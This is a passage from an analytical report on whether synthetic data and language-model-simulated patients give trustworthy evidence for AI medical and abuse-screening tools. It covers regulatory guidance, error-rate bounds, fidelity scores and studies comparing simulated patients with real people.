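Separate FDA guidance from 2023 deals with the credibility of computer models in device applications. It covers models based on physics or physiology, not purely statistical ones, so it wouldn't apply to a generator of questionnaire answers. Its reasoning is still useful. A company needs stronger evidence for a model when a decision depends more heavily on it and when a wrong decision would have worse consequences. ShishuRaksha AI's accuracy claim depends entirely on the generator, and an error could leave a child with an abuser.

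The agency also does its own research on synthetic data, mostly medical images. FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes digital models of the body and replicas of scanners, which researchers combine to produce large sets of artificial images. One project simulates breast imaging, and another generates CT scans of bleeding in children's heads. The stated aim is to supplement patient data.

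Research with simulated X-ray images is a poor precedent for testing AI screening on invented cases of child abuse. Physicists know how X-rays pass through tissue, and engineers can check a simulated scanner against a real one. Testers also know exactly where a simulated tumour is because they put it there. No comparable theory predicts what an abused nine-year-old will write about her family, or whether she will write anything.

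For generative AI, such as a chatbot that talks to people in distress, the FDA issued a discussion paper in August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not guidance and changes no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies bring devices to market, describes a two-part evaluation. Developers would first run the finished product through many non-clinical tests. One would check whether it recognises and escalates emergencies, and would also count needless escalation as a fault.

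Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options, in rising order of rigour, are:

- old cases from real patients
- live cases with the output hidden from staff
- conversations with trained actors
- clinicians' judgements of real cases
- a prospective study

Companies could add synthetic cases to the old ones where data are thin, and not every product would need a prospective study.

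The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a product in one group of people. That is a fair point about software that changes often, but the approach suits abuse screening badly because monitoring works only when errors come to light. If a tool fails to flag an abused child who has told nobody, the company is unlikely to find out.

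### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The most detailed advice on synthetic data is *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), from an expert group that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) convened with a health policy think-tank. The paper stresses that it isn't official guidance. It deals mainly with tables of data, such as questionnaire scores, and leaves out free text and images, so it would cover only part of ShishuRaksha AI.

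The group thinks evidence for a regulator should usually not be purely synthetic unless the company has a very strong justification. In the glossary, unseen real data is the gold standard for external validation, but synthetic test sets may be acceptable if the company can justify them. The advice sets out four levels of reliance on synthetic data, from supplementing a large real dataset to depending mainly on synthetic data with no further real-world evidence or expert adjustment. Koli and Jely's test is at or near the fourth level.

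Two parts of this advice conflict for child abuse screening. Reich and colleagues list ethical barriers to collecting real data among the legitimate reasons for using synthetic data, but they also advise relying less on synthetic data as the risk of the device rises. Abuse screening has both serious ethical barriers and high risk, and the advice includes no rule for which should take priority. Reich and colleagues also expect companies to show that their synthetic data match real data, both one variable at a time and in how the variables relate to each other, which a developer with no real data can't do.

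The MHRA has been working on the problem with companies in a test scheme called the AI Airlock. Slides from MHRA (2025) list the validation of language models and synthetic data as one of the pilot's four topics.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. The Act doesn't forbid synthetic test data, but a developer would struggle to show that synthetic cases represent real children in a particular country.

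Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. As passed, the Act's duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026 for most systems and from August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

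### Could synthetic patients count as evidence?

Some people in industry want regulators to accept synthetic patients more readily. Guitart (2026), in *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients*, argues that trials in rare diseases often can't recruit enough people, and that placebo groups can be unethical where a treatment already exists. Guitart proposes that synthetic patients could fill out the comparison group, and that regulators would accept them if the company showed that they were representative, useful, reproducible, fully documented and protective of privacy.

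Under this proposal, a company would first document the real patients whose data it used to build the generator. It would then submit the synthetic patients and evidence of their quality. One recommended check is to train a prediction model on the synthetic patients, test it on real ones, and compare it with a model trained on real patients. If the two models perform about equally well, the synthetic data have probably kept the patterns that matter for that prediction.

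Guitart acknowledges that nobody has tried the idea in a regulatory submission, and that no drug or device has reached the market mainly on synthetic evidence. The check also fails when a company creates synthetic patients to represent a group missing from its data, because the company has no real patients from that group to compare them with. In that case, Guitart calls for stronger evidence from other sources.

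Alshreef (2026) argues in *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* that synthetic cases may help to train or stress-test a model, but that a model tested only on synthetic cases should not be called clinically validated, however well it scored. Alshreef recommends that researchers who can't find an independent group of patients use weaker tests on real patients, such as testing on later patients from the same hospital or leaving out one hospital at a time, and label their claims accordingly.

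Both papers are single-author opinion pieces, and they disagree less than they seem to. They differ over whether synthetic patients that faithfully copy real ones can replace some additional real patients. Guitart mainly discusses comparison groups in drug trials. The proposal starts from real patients' records, so it would not support an accuracy claim based on rules and published averages.

Alshreef's argument is stronger when the goal is to measure a screening tool's errors. A synthetic copy of a dataset can't include kinds of people who were missing from the original, and the tool may fail on those people.

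### What regulators accept in practice

Many AI devices reach the market with much less evidence than the full sequence of studies would provide. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) examined the public FDA records of 903 devices. It found a clinical performance study reported for 505 devices (55.9%), an explicit statement that no such study had been done for 218 (24.1%), and no information either way for 180 (19.9%).

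Even when a study existed, the public record often gave few details about it. About half of the 505 records didn't give the study's design. Of the rest, 193 described a retrospective study, 41 a prospective study without randomisation, and 12 a randomised trial. Only about a third of the 505 records gave sensitivity or specificity. The companies may have given the FDA more in confidence, so these figures cover only what a hospital can check for itself.

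One reason is that 97% of these devices went through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company doesn't always need new clinical evidence, and the older device may have been cleared the same way.

Windecker and colleagues found that recalled devices were less likely to have a reported clinical study (30% of the 43 recalled devices versus 57% of the others). Faulty equipment could explain some of this difference, because two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others.

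Evidence of benefit is much rarer. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked at 1,357 devices and could link only 34 to registered trials, four of which were retrospective. Three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They found registrations through links on FDA summary pages, so they probably missed some trials, but they would have to have missed a great many for tr

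evidence to be common. Almost all the trials they found excluded children.

Given this record, FDA clearance alone is weak evidence that a screening tool helps anyone. The record doesn't justify testing on invented cases, however. Most of these devices read medical images, often with a specialist looking at the same scan, and the stored scans used to test them still come from real patients.

### Tools outside device law

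Many tools that screen for abuse will never go before a device regulator. US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and abuse is not a disease. A tool that its developer says can detect post-traumatic stress disorder is closer to that definition than one that its developer says can help a social worker decide which family to visit, even if both use the same questionnaire. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA has also not settled which generative AI functions count as devices.

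Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a statistical model to help child welfare hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county commissioned an independent evaluation, although medical device law didn't require one.

General AI law can apply to software that medical device law doesn't cover. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats permitted emotion recognition as high-risk. A European version of ShishuRaksha AI that kept its facial-expression channel would have to comply with those rules even if it were not classified as a medical device.

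Koli and Jely intend their tool for Bangladesh, where none of these American, British or European rules apply. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe FDA clearance as a common route to markets abroad, but a standalone tool for counsellors and charities may never be submitted for it. Unless the Bangladeshi authorities set their own requirements, the school or charity that adopts the tool will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

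## When does a score on synthetic cases carry over to real people?

A tool's error rate on synthetic cases equals its real error rate if the kinds of case it gets wrong are as common in the synthetic data as in the population. The synthetic data can be unrealistic in other ways without affecting the result. But a developer without real cases can't check whether those kinds of case are equally common, and if the generator is hand-written, the developer's assumptions largely determine the score.

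### The matching condition

Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, define the two error rates in the same way. Let X be everything the tool sees about a person (the features), Y the person's true label and f(X) the tool's verdict. Under "0-1 loss", which counts a wrong verdict as 1 and a right one as 0, the real error rate R(f) is the probability that f(X) differs from Y for a random member of the real population. The synthetic error rate R̃(f) is the same probability for a random case from the generator.

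Whether scores on synthetic cases and real people agree depends on the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of features and label occurs. In the invented example below, the only feature is whether a child is withdrawn.

| Per 100 children | Generator | Real school |
|---|---|---|
| Abused and withdrawn | 18 | 10 |
| Abused but not withdrawn | 2 | 10 |
| Not abused but withdrawn | 8 | 16 |
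| Neither | 72 | 64 |

A tool that flags every withdrawn child makes 10 errors per 100 generated children and 26 per 100 real ones. Its sensitivity is 90% in the test and 50% in the school. The generator produces the right numbers of abused children (20) and withdrawn children (26), and its only error is that it makes abuse and withdrawal occur together too often.

A tool that flags nobody would miss the 20 abused children in both columns, so synthetic cases from the same generator would give its exact error rate. A generator can therefore be accurate for one tool and misleading for another.

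The gap between the two error rates has an upper limit:

|R(f) − R̃(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

P is the real joint distribution, Q is the generator's, and TV is the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across all combinations. In the table, each of the four rows differs by 8, so the distance is 16 per 100, or 0.16. This equals the gap between 10 errors and 26. The limit holds for every tool because the distance is also the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of combinations, and the combinations a tool gets wrong are one such set.

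A developer with only synthetic cases can't calculate this distance, because it depends on P. It would be hard to estimate even with real cases. ShishuRaksha AI has twenty yes/no drawing markers, which have more than a million possible combinations, so most would never appear in a study of ordinary size. A developer who had labelled real cases would do better to run the tool on them and count its mistakes.

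A small distance between the synthetic and real data isn't very reassuring when the condition is rare. Suppose 2% of children are abused, and a generator gets their behavior completely wrong but is right about all the other children. The distance is only 0.02. A tool could then catch every abused child in the test but none in the school, and its overall error rate would rise by only two percentage points.

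### A hand-written generator fixes the answer in advance

With simple rules, the author of a generator can work out the test result before generating a single case. Suppose that questionnaire scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that the average is higher by d among traumatised children. Now pick one child at random from each group and subtract the second child's score from the traumatised child's. The difference also follows a bell curve. Its average is d, and its standard deviation is √2 because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

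AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The AUC is 0.76 if the author sets d to 1 and 0.58 if the author sets it to 0.3.

The result still follows from the rules when the data include noise or the rules are complicated. Random measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would widen both curves and lower the first result from 0.76 to 0.74, which the author could also have calculated beforehand. With many features and complicated rules, the calculation is too hard to do by hand, and running the test is a convenient way to do it.

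So two developers who disagree about children's drawings can each get the result they expect, one by setting d to 1 and the other by setting it to 0.

### Combining channels

The benefit of combining several channels also depends on an assumption. In the Bangladeshi test, the three single-channel AUCs were 0.756, 0.768 and 0.774. Solving the formula above for d gives separations of 0.98, 1.04 and 1.06, which average about 1.03.

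How much the three achieve together depends on whether they go wrong about the same children. Let ρ be the correlation between any two channels within each group, that is, among traumatised children and among the others. For three channels of about equal strength, the best possible combination has a separation of

d × √(3 / (1 + 2ρ))

The resulting AUCs are:

| Correlation between channels (ρ) | AUC of all three combined |
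|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 |

Combining the channels raises the AUC from 0.77 to 0.90 when there is no correlation, but adds almost nothing when the correlation is 0.8. All four rows have the same three single-channel results, so a developer can't use those results to determine which row is right.

Errors in real channels are probably correlated. A child who reads poorly may misunderstand the questionnaire and also write very little. A programmer who generates each channel separately from the label sets that correlation to zero, perhaps without noticing the choice. Koli and Jely's combined AUC of 0.874 is near the top of the table, but the score may be partly due to the text features they made from the label.

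Researchers in causal modelling, who build software that infers cause and effect from data, have debated the same problem. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, found that 74 of 91 papers evaluating such software used synthetic data, and 30 used nothing else. They object that synthetic data tend to share the assumptions of the researcher who wrote the algorithm, and that a generator can include only known influences. The researcher also has many settings to choose from, and can easily create a favourable test without intending to.

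Gentzel and colleagues compared tests on real and synthetic data, using three real software systems in which they could change a setting and observe the effect. They fitted models to data from these systems, generated synthetic data from the models, and ran the same algorithms on both the real and the synthetic data. The results differed substantially between the two, and also depended on which method they had used to build the models. They still recommend synthetic data for finding out how an algorithm behaves under different conditions, but want researchers to use real data as well.

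### Generators fitted to real records

Scores on synthetic cases are a better guide to performance on real people when the cases come from a generator fitted to real records rather than from hand-written rules. But a tool trained and tested on the same generator's output can still score higher than it would on real people.

van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, demonstrated this with an earlier type of neural-network generator. They fitted it to real data, trained a classifier on part of its output, and tested the classifier twice: on the rest of the synthetic output, and on real data that the generator had never seen. Averaged over five datasets, the score was 0.841 on synthetic data and 0.738 on real data.

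| Dataset | Score on synthetic data | Score on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Moons (artificial shapes) | 0.892 | 0.775 |
| Circles (artificial shapes) | 0.819 | 0.508 |
| Adult income | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.877 | 0.711 |
| Covid-19 | 0.832 | 0.912 |

The synthetic test overestimated performance on three datasets, was almost exactly right on one and underestimated it on another, so a developer can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. Two of the overestimates came from toy datasets, but the third, a gap of 0.17, came from real prostate cancer records.

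The overestimates arise because a generator fitted to a limited number of records copies their chance quirks along with the real patterns. The classifier learns these quirks, which raises its score on the synthetic test set, where they also appear. In the prostate cancer data, the overestimate appeared when the researchers made the generator complex enough to memorise such quirks.

Their remedy is to fit several generators to the same records from different random starting points, train the classifier on the output of one, and test it on the output of the others. Each generator has partly different quirks, so learning one generator's quirks raises the classifier's score less. With 20 generators, the average score was 0.724, slightly below the real score of 0.738. This doesn't remove errors that all the generators share, and they probably share some because they learn from the same records.

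A developer with no real records has even less protection. Koli and Jely trained and tested their tree models on cases from one set of hand-written rules. Writing several sets would show how much the score depends on the rule writer's choices, but not which set is closest to real children.

### A million patients with diabetes

Some newer results with fitted generators are encouraging. In *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort*, Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) used the records of 908,673 adults with diabetes in Andalusia, Spain. They fitted a generator to 80% of the patients, produced 800,000 synthetic ones, and discarded about an eighth of these, mostly because they had no diabetes diagnosis or no recorded sex. They then trained a model on the rest to predict which patients would develop chronic kidney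 disease. On the real patients they had held back, the model reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for an identical model trained on real records.

This is good evidence that synthetic records can help researchers develop a tool without access to private files, but it doesn't support testing on synthetic patients, because both AUCs were measured on real ones. The generator also learned from the records of several hundred thousand real patients, far more than anyone has for child abuse in Bangladesh.

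Synthetic data has worked less well in medical imaging. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies and found that software trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than software trained on real ones. Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped a little, raising AUC by a median of 4.0%. In the Spanish study, where real records were plentiful, adding synthetic patients didn't help.

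Even with so much data, the Spanish generator made substantially larger errors in how common a condition was when fewer than 5% of patients had it. It also reversed the relationship between some pairs of very rare conditions, so that illnesses that tended to occur together in real patients tended to occur apart in synthetic ones.

That is a serious limitation for screening, where the people who matter most are usually rare.

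In Covid-19 data, van Breugel and colleagues found that classifiers trained on a single synthetic dataset did about as well overall as one trained on real data, but worse for most of the under-represented groups. An overall score can hide this difference because a small group contributes little to the average.

### What fidelity scores miss

Developers often support a synthetic dataset with fidelity scores, which measure how closely it resembles the real data. A common score is 1 minus the total variation distance between the real and synthetic data, calculated separately for each column, such as age group or diagnosis. A score of 1 means that each value in the column makes up the same share of both datasets.

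The hypothetical generator at the start of this section would score a perfect 1 on both columns, because it produces the right numbers of abused and withdrawn children. The tool's sensitivity would still be 90% in the test and 50% in the school. A score that compares pairs of columns would reveal this fault, but not one that involves three or more columns together.

Ortuño and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. In the real records, women were diagnosed at slightly higher rates than men in early adulthood, lower rates from about 45 to 65, and higher rates again in old age. The researchers made five synthetic versions of the same patients and checked each for this pattern. One followed it closely, some showed the changes late, and one fluctuated in a way that made no medical sense. That last version scored highest of the five on relationships between pairs of columns, at 0.971,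 while the version closest to the real pattern scored 0.970.

Synthetic images can mislead in the same way. In *Enhancing Privacy* (2025), synthetic CT and MRI scans looked realistic and scored well on widely used similarity measures but lacked details that software needed to outline tumours on real scans.

OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation* describes a 2026 study of radiomics, the analysis of numerical measurements taken from medical scans. Using 50 public datasets and three generators, García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether five quality scores for synthetic data predicted how much the data improved a model's performance in a simulated external validation. Quality and improvement were moderately and positively correlated across all results, but the correlation disappeared when each generator was considered separately.

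This can happen when one generator both scores higher and produces more useful data than another. The scores then help distinguish between generators, but a developer who has already chosen one learns nothing from a higher score on one of its datasets. Statisticians call it an ecological fallacy to assume that a pattern between groups also holds within each group. Choosing a generator by its quality scores also did worse in this study than training on the real data. The study was about training, so it doesn't directly show that quality scores fail for test sets, but it gives developers little reason to rely on them there.

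Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that a collaboration led by Virginia Tech has developed a statistical tool to check whether AI-generated images are accurate enough for clinical trials of imaging devices. Better scores may come, but a developer who has no real cases can't use any score to compare synthetic cases with them.

Koul and colleagues use the term "synthetic trust" for unwarranted confidence in models trained on synthetic data, which comes from assuming that the data preserve the medical patterns and diversity of a real population. They blame several familiar biases. People overrate advanced technology, accept automated results without checking them, and more readily believe data that fit their expectations. This last bias is a particular danger when hand-written rules generate the data, because the rules reflect their author's expectations.

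They suggest three limits as examples: a difference of at most 10% between the real and synthetic distributions, a drop in sensitivity of at most 5% for under-represented groups, and a risk of at most 1% that someone could identify a real patient. The first limit is far too loose for a rare condition. If it refers to total variation distance and 2% of children are abused, a generator could get every abused child wrong and still pass easily. The second limit is more useful because it concerns the tool's mistakes, but measuring it requires real people from those groups.

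### Getting the ranking right

Synthetic cases might still show which of several tools is best, even if all the scores are wrong. This is a weaker goal than predicting how each tool will score on real people, and easier to reach.

*Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2018) considers a hospital that wants outside researchers to find the best prediction method for its patients but can't share their records. The hospital could give out synthetic records instead, provided that the method that performs best on those would also perform best on the real ones.

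They call their measure synthetic ranking agreement. Take k methods. Train and test each one on real data to get its real score R, and train and test it on synthetic data to get its synthetic score S. For each pair of methods, i and j, check whether the same one wins both times, which is true when

(R_i − R_j) × (S_i − S_j) > 0

The agreement is the share of method pairs that the synthetic data ranks in the same order as the real data. If three methods score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 on real data and 0.95, 0.96 and 0.85 on synthetic data, the synthetic test reverses the order of the first two methods but ranks the other two pairs correctly, so the agreement is two-thirds. The agreement depends on which methods are compared, and including many near-identical versions of one method can distort it.

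Faults can make tools' scores inaccurate without changing how the tools rank. Under Menon and colleagues' formula for wrong labels, for example, a tool with a higher true AUC still has a higher measured AUC, apart from chance variation, as long as fewer than half the labels in each group are wrong.

Other faults do change how models rank. van Breugel and colleagues compared seven types of model on the prostate cancer data. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, was best on real patients but came fourth on synthetic ones. The synthetic test favoured complex models that could imitate the generator. It ranked 13 of the 21 pairs of models correctly (62%), compared with about half for guessing. Testing on the output of other generators, as in their remedy, ranked all seven correctly.

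Xu and colleagues worked out when comparisons between models on synthetic data will be reliable. They treat matching the full real distribution as the hardest goal, matching the performance of models trained on real data as easier, and ranking models correctly as the easiest. Two types of model will be ranked correctly if the true gap between them is large enough to outweigh the differences between real and synthetic data. This can hold even when the generator produces poor labels.

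The earlier limit on error rates gives a similar but cruder rule for finished tools. If the real error rates of two tools differ by more than twice the total variation distance, the synthetic test must rank them correctly. In the example of the withdrawn children, the gap would have to exceed 32 percentage points. With a smaller gap, the ranking may well be right, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. To apply either version of the rule, the developer needs to know the true gap and the distance, and can't know either without real cases.

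### A test with faces

The best recent evidence on ranking comes from face recognition, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 finished models on 12 sets of synthetic faces and seven standard sets of real ones. They compared the resulting model rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when unrelated and −1 when reversed.

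| Synthetic set | Average rank correlation with the real sets |
|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 0.77 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 |

The top two synthetic sets agreed with the real sets about as well as the real sets agreed with one another, so a synthetic test can rank tools reliably, at least in this field. But the bottom two were designed specifically for testing, and anyone relying on ControlFace10k would have tended to choose the worse models.

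Borsukiewicz and colleagues could tell the good synthetic sets from the bad only because they had seven real sets to compare them with. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard fidelity score for images, wouldn't have been enough. The sets with the worst FIDs were poor tests, but CemiFace ranked the models less accurately than either of the top two sets despite having better FIDs.

Face recognition is also a favourable case, because two generated pictures of the same invented person are known to be a match. Someone building a generator of abused children's answers has to guess how abuse affects those answers.

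The scores were uncertain even when the ranking was nearly correct. Accuracy on the two best synthetic sets differed from accuracy on the real ones by only about 0.03 on average. But at the strictest setting, which allows no false matches, the share of genuine pairs wrongly rejected differed by about 0.24. Real test sets also vary in difficulty, so part of this gap would exist between any two of them. Still, someone using the synthetic scores to choose a threshold for a working system could have been badly misled.

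Whether a screening tool should be used depends on its error rates on real people. Suppose a synthetic test correctly ranks tool A above tool B, and that in a real school A has a sensitivity of 40% and B of 30%, both with a specificity of 88%. At a prevalence of 2%, A would find 8 of the 20 abused children among 1,000 pupils and wrongly flag about 118 others. The school could use the ranking to choose A over B, but not to predict these numbers or to judge whether finding 8 children is worth 118 false alarms.

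The school's other option is to carry on without a tool and rely on teachers, relatives and the children themselves to raise concerns. The ranking would have to include that option too, but synthetic cases can't test how well teachers notice problems in children they have known for years.

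## Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

Developers often test chatbots and interview software by having a language model play the patient, because a fixed set of generated questionnaires can't test a tool that asks its own questions. These simulated patients tend to be wordier, more cooperative and more like one another than real people are. When researchers gave the same medical problems to people and to simulated patients, the simulated results predicted the human results poorly.

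### From persona to score

VERA-MH is a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it works:

1. Clinicians and developers choose the scenario, a conversation between a chatbot and someone who may be at risk, and write a scoring guide.
2. They create 100 personas, each with an age, a gender, a level of suicide risk, a tendency to disclose or hold back, and other traits. Thirty personas are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk.
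3. A language model receives one persona as its instructions and talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. Each persona has two conversations.
4. A second language model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions about it, mostly yes-or-no, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts. The answers determine a rating on each of five aspects of safety.

Testing one company's chatbot this way costs about $220, which explains much of the method's appeal.

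The scoring step seems to work fairly well. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version with ten personas. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between their consensus and the language model that did the scoring was 0.81.

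The personas were less reliable. The clinicians also judged each simulated user's suicide risk, and their judgement matched the instructions in 71.6% of ratings. In nine out of ten mismatches, they saw less risk than the instructions specified. Their judgement of how openly the user disclosed matched in only 36.5% of ratings, close to the one third expected from guessing among the three levels.

The instructions given to a simulated patient usually supply the label used to evaluate the screening tool. Suppose the instructions specify high risk, but a clinician and the tool both rate the conversation as low risk. With a real patient, a fuller assessment might show which was right, but a simulated patient has no life outside the conversation to assess.

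The personas also share a problem with hand-written generators. Within each risk level, the designers assigned the other traits independently and at random, so social isolation should be about as common among low-risk personas as among high-risk ones, unless the clinicians who checked the final list changed this.

### The same problems for people and simulations

The most direct medical comparison is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined having one of ten medical problems. They had to say what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

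Three groups could each consult a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, use short, plain language and invent no symptoms. It had ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in all.

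| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition. This was partly because they left things out. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, although the participant had a written description to work from. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

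Participants also often left relevant conditions out of their final answers even when the models had mentioned them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answer.

A developer who tested only on simulated patients would have expected much better results than the human participants got. The simulations also did not correctly predict which scenarios were hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated answers about which action to take were correct or none were. Human results varied far more within a combination.

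Bean and colleagues used regression to estimate how much human accuracy changes, on average, for each one-point change in simulated accuracy. For the choice of action, the coefficients and their margins of error were 0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 for Command R+, so only the GPT-4o result is clearly above zero. A coefficient of 0.33 means that human accuracy would be about 33 points higher in a scenario where every simulated patient succeeded than in one where every simulated patient failed. For naming conditions, the coefficients were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores were not a useful guide to which scenarios people would find difficult.

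The study has limits that could bias its results in different directions. Its models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A newer model might also play a patient better, especially with more detailed instructions. The study also compared simulated patients with people pretending to be ill, not with real patients. Someone with real chest pain knows where it hurts without having to read about it, but may be too frightened to describe it clearly.

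### Too helpful to be a customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how simulated users behave differently from real ones. It used an existing test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight. In 165 tasks, 451 people played the customer, and then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

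They combined the results into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four compare behaviour, one compares how often the agent succeeded, and one compares the customers' ratings of the agent. The behaviour scores are built from measures such as the share of short messages. If that share is M for the simulator and H for people, then

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity score of only 6.7. On the full index, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

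The four kinds of behaviour were:

- **Communication style.** Simulators wrote at length and were uniformly polite. By the researchers' word count, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.
- **Information.** Simulators tended to give full details at once, such as a name, email address and order number, where a person might just ask for help with a return.
- **Clarification.** Some simulators hedged too much and others too little. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did.
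- **Reaction to errors.** People complained, while simulators more often changed tack politely. This measure is rough, because it counts words across the whole conversation and not just after a mistake.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode".

Within OpenAI's GPT series, stronger models tended to be better simulators, but this did not hold reliably across general models. Four models trained specifically for role-play or human-like conversation did no better. Telling one simulator how people behave made some features more human but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

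Returning a parcel is very different from disclosing abuse, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. But research on simulated psychiatric patients has found some of the same faults.

### Simulating depression

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with depression to people in crowd-sourced and acted conversations about depression. It tested seven language models, each with two methods of turning a patient profile into a role.

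The people wrote an average of 18 words per message, while the simulated patients wrote between 64 and 319, depending on the model and method. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people were still in what psychologists call the "problem" stage, repeating the same story with little reflection. The simulated patients began leaving that stage around the third turn and soon sounded more positive. They also wrote almost no neutral or filler messages, which were common among the people.

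Here too, bigger models were not reliably better. A small Llama model had the highest overall score, 61.8 out of 100, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored below the smaller gpt-oss-20b with both methods. Scores seemed to depend more on the method than on the model.

Twenty mental health professionals then read pairs of simulated excerpts and chose the one that sounded more like a real patient. Their majority choice agreed with the benchmark's ranking in 92% of comparisons, though these included only pairs ranked at least four places apart. Individual professionals agreed with one another only moderately. They described the less convincing patients as too polished, articulate and quick to suggest solutions. The more convincing ones hesitated, corrected themselves and used simpler words.

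Newer methods have improved on this. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a map of how a patient's thoughts, emotions and behaviour affect one another. For instance, anxiety may lead someone to avoid talking about a problem, which increases their isolation and then their anxiety. The simulator hides some of these links at first, but they can emerge during the conversation. The researchers trained it using material from 516 published psychotherapy cases.

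Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed SimAI and three older simulators for 15 minutes each. SimAI received the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and resemblance to a real patient (4.47). One evaluator praised short, exhausted answers such as "Numb", which suggests that SimAI has at least partly overcome the wordiness that Hoang and colleagues found. It scored 3.87 for staying consistently in role, below the best older simulator's 4.47.

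SimAI's behavior also varied more than the others' across repeated runs of the same short profile. More variety should help, given how often all ten simulated patients in the *Nature Medicine* study succeeded or failed together. But a varied simulator can still produce some behaviors more or less often than real patients do.

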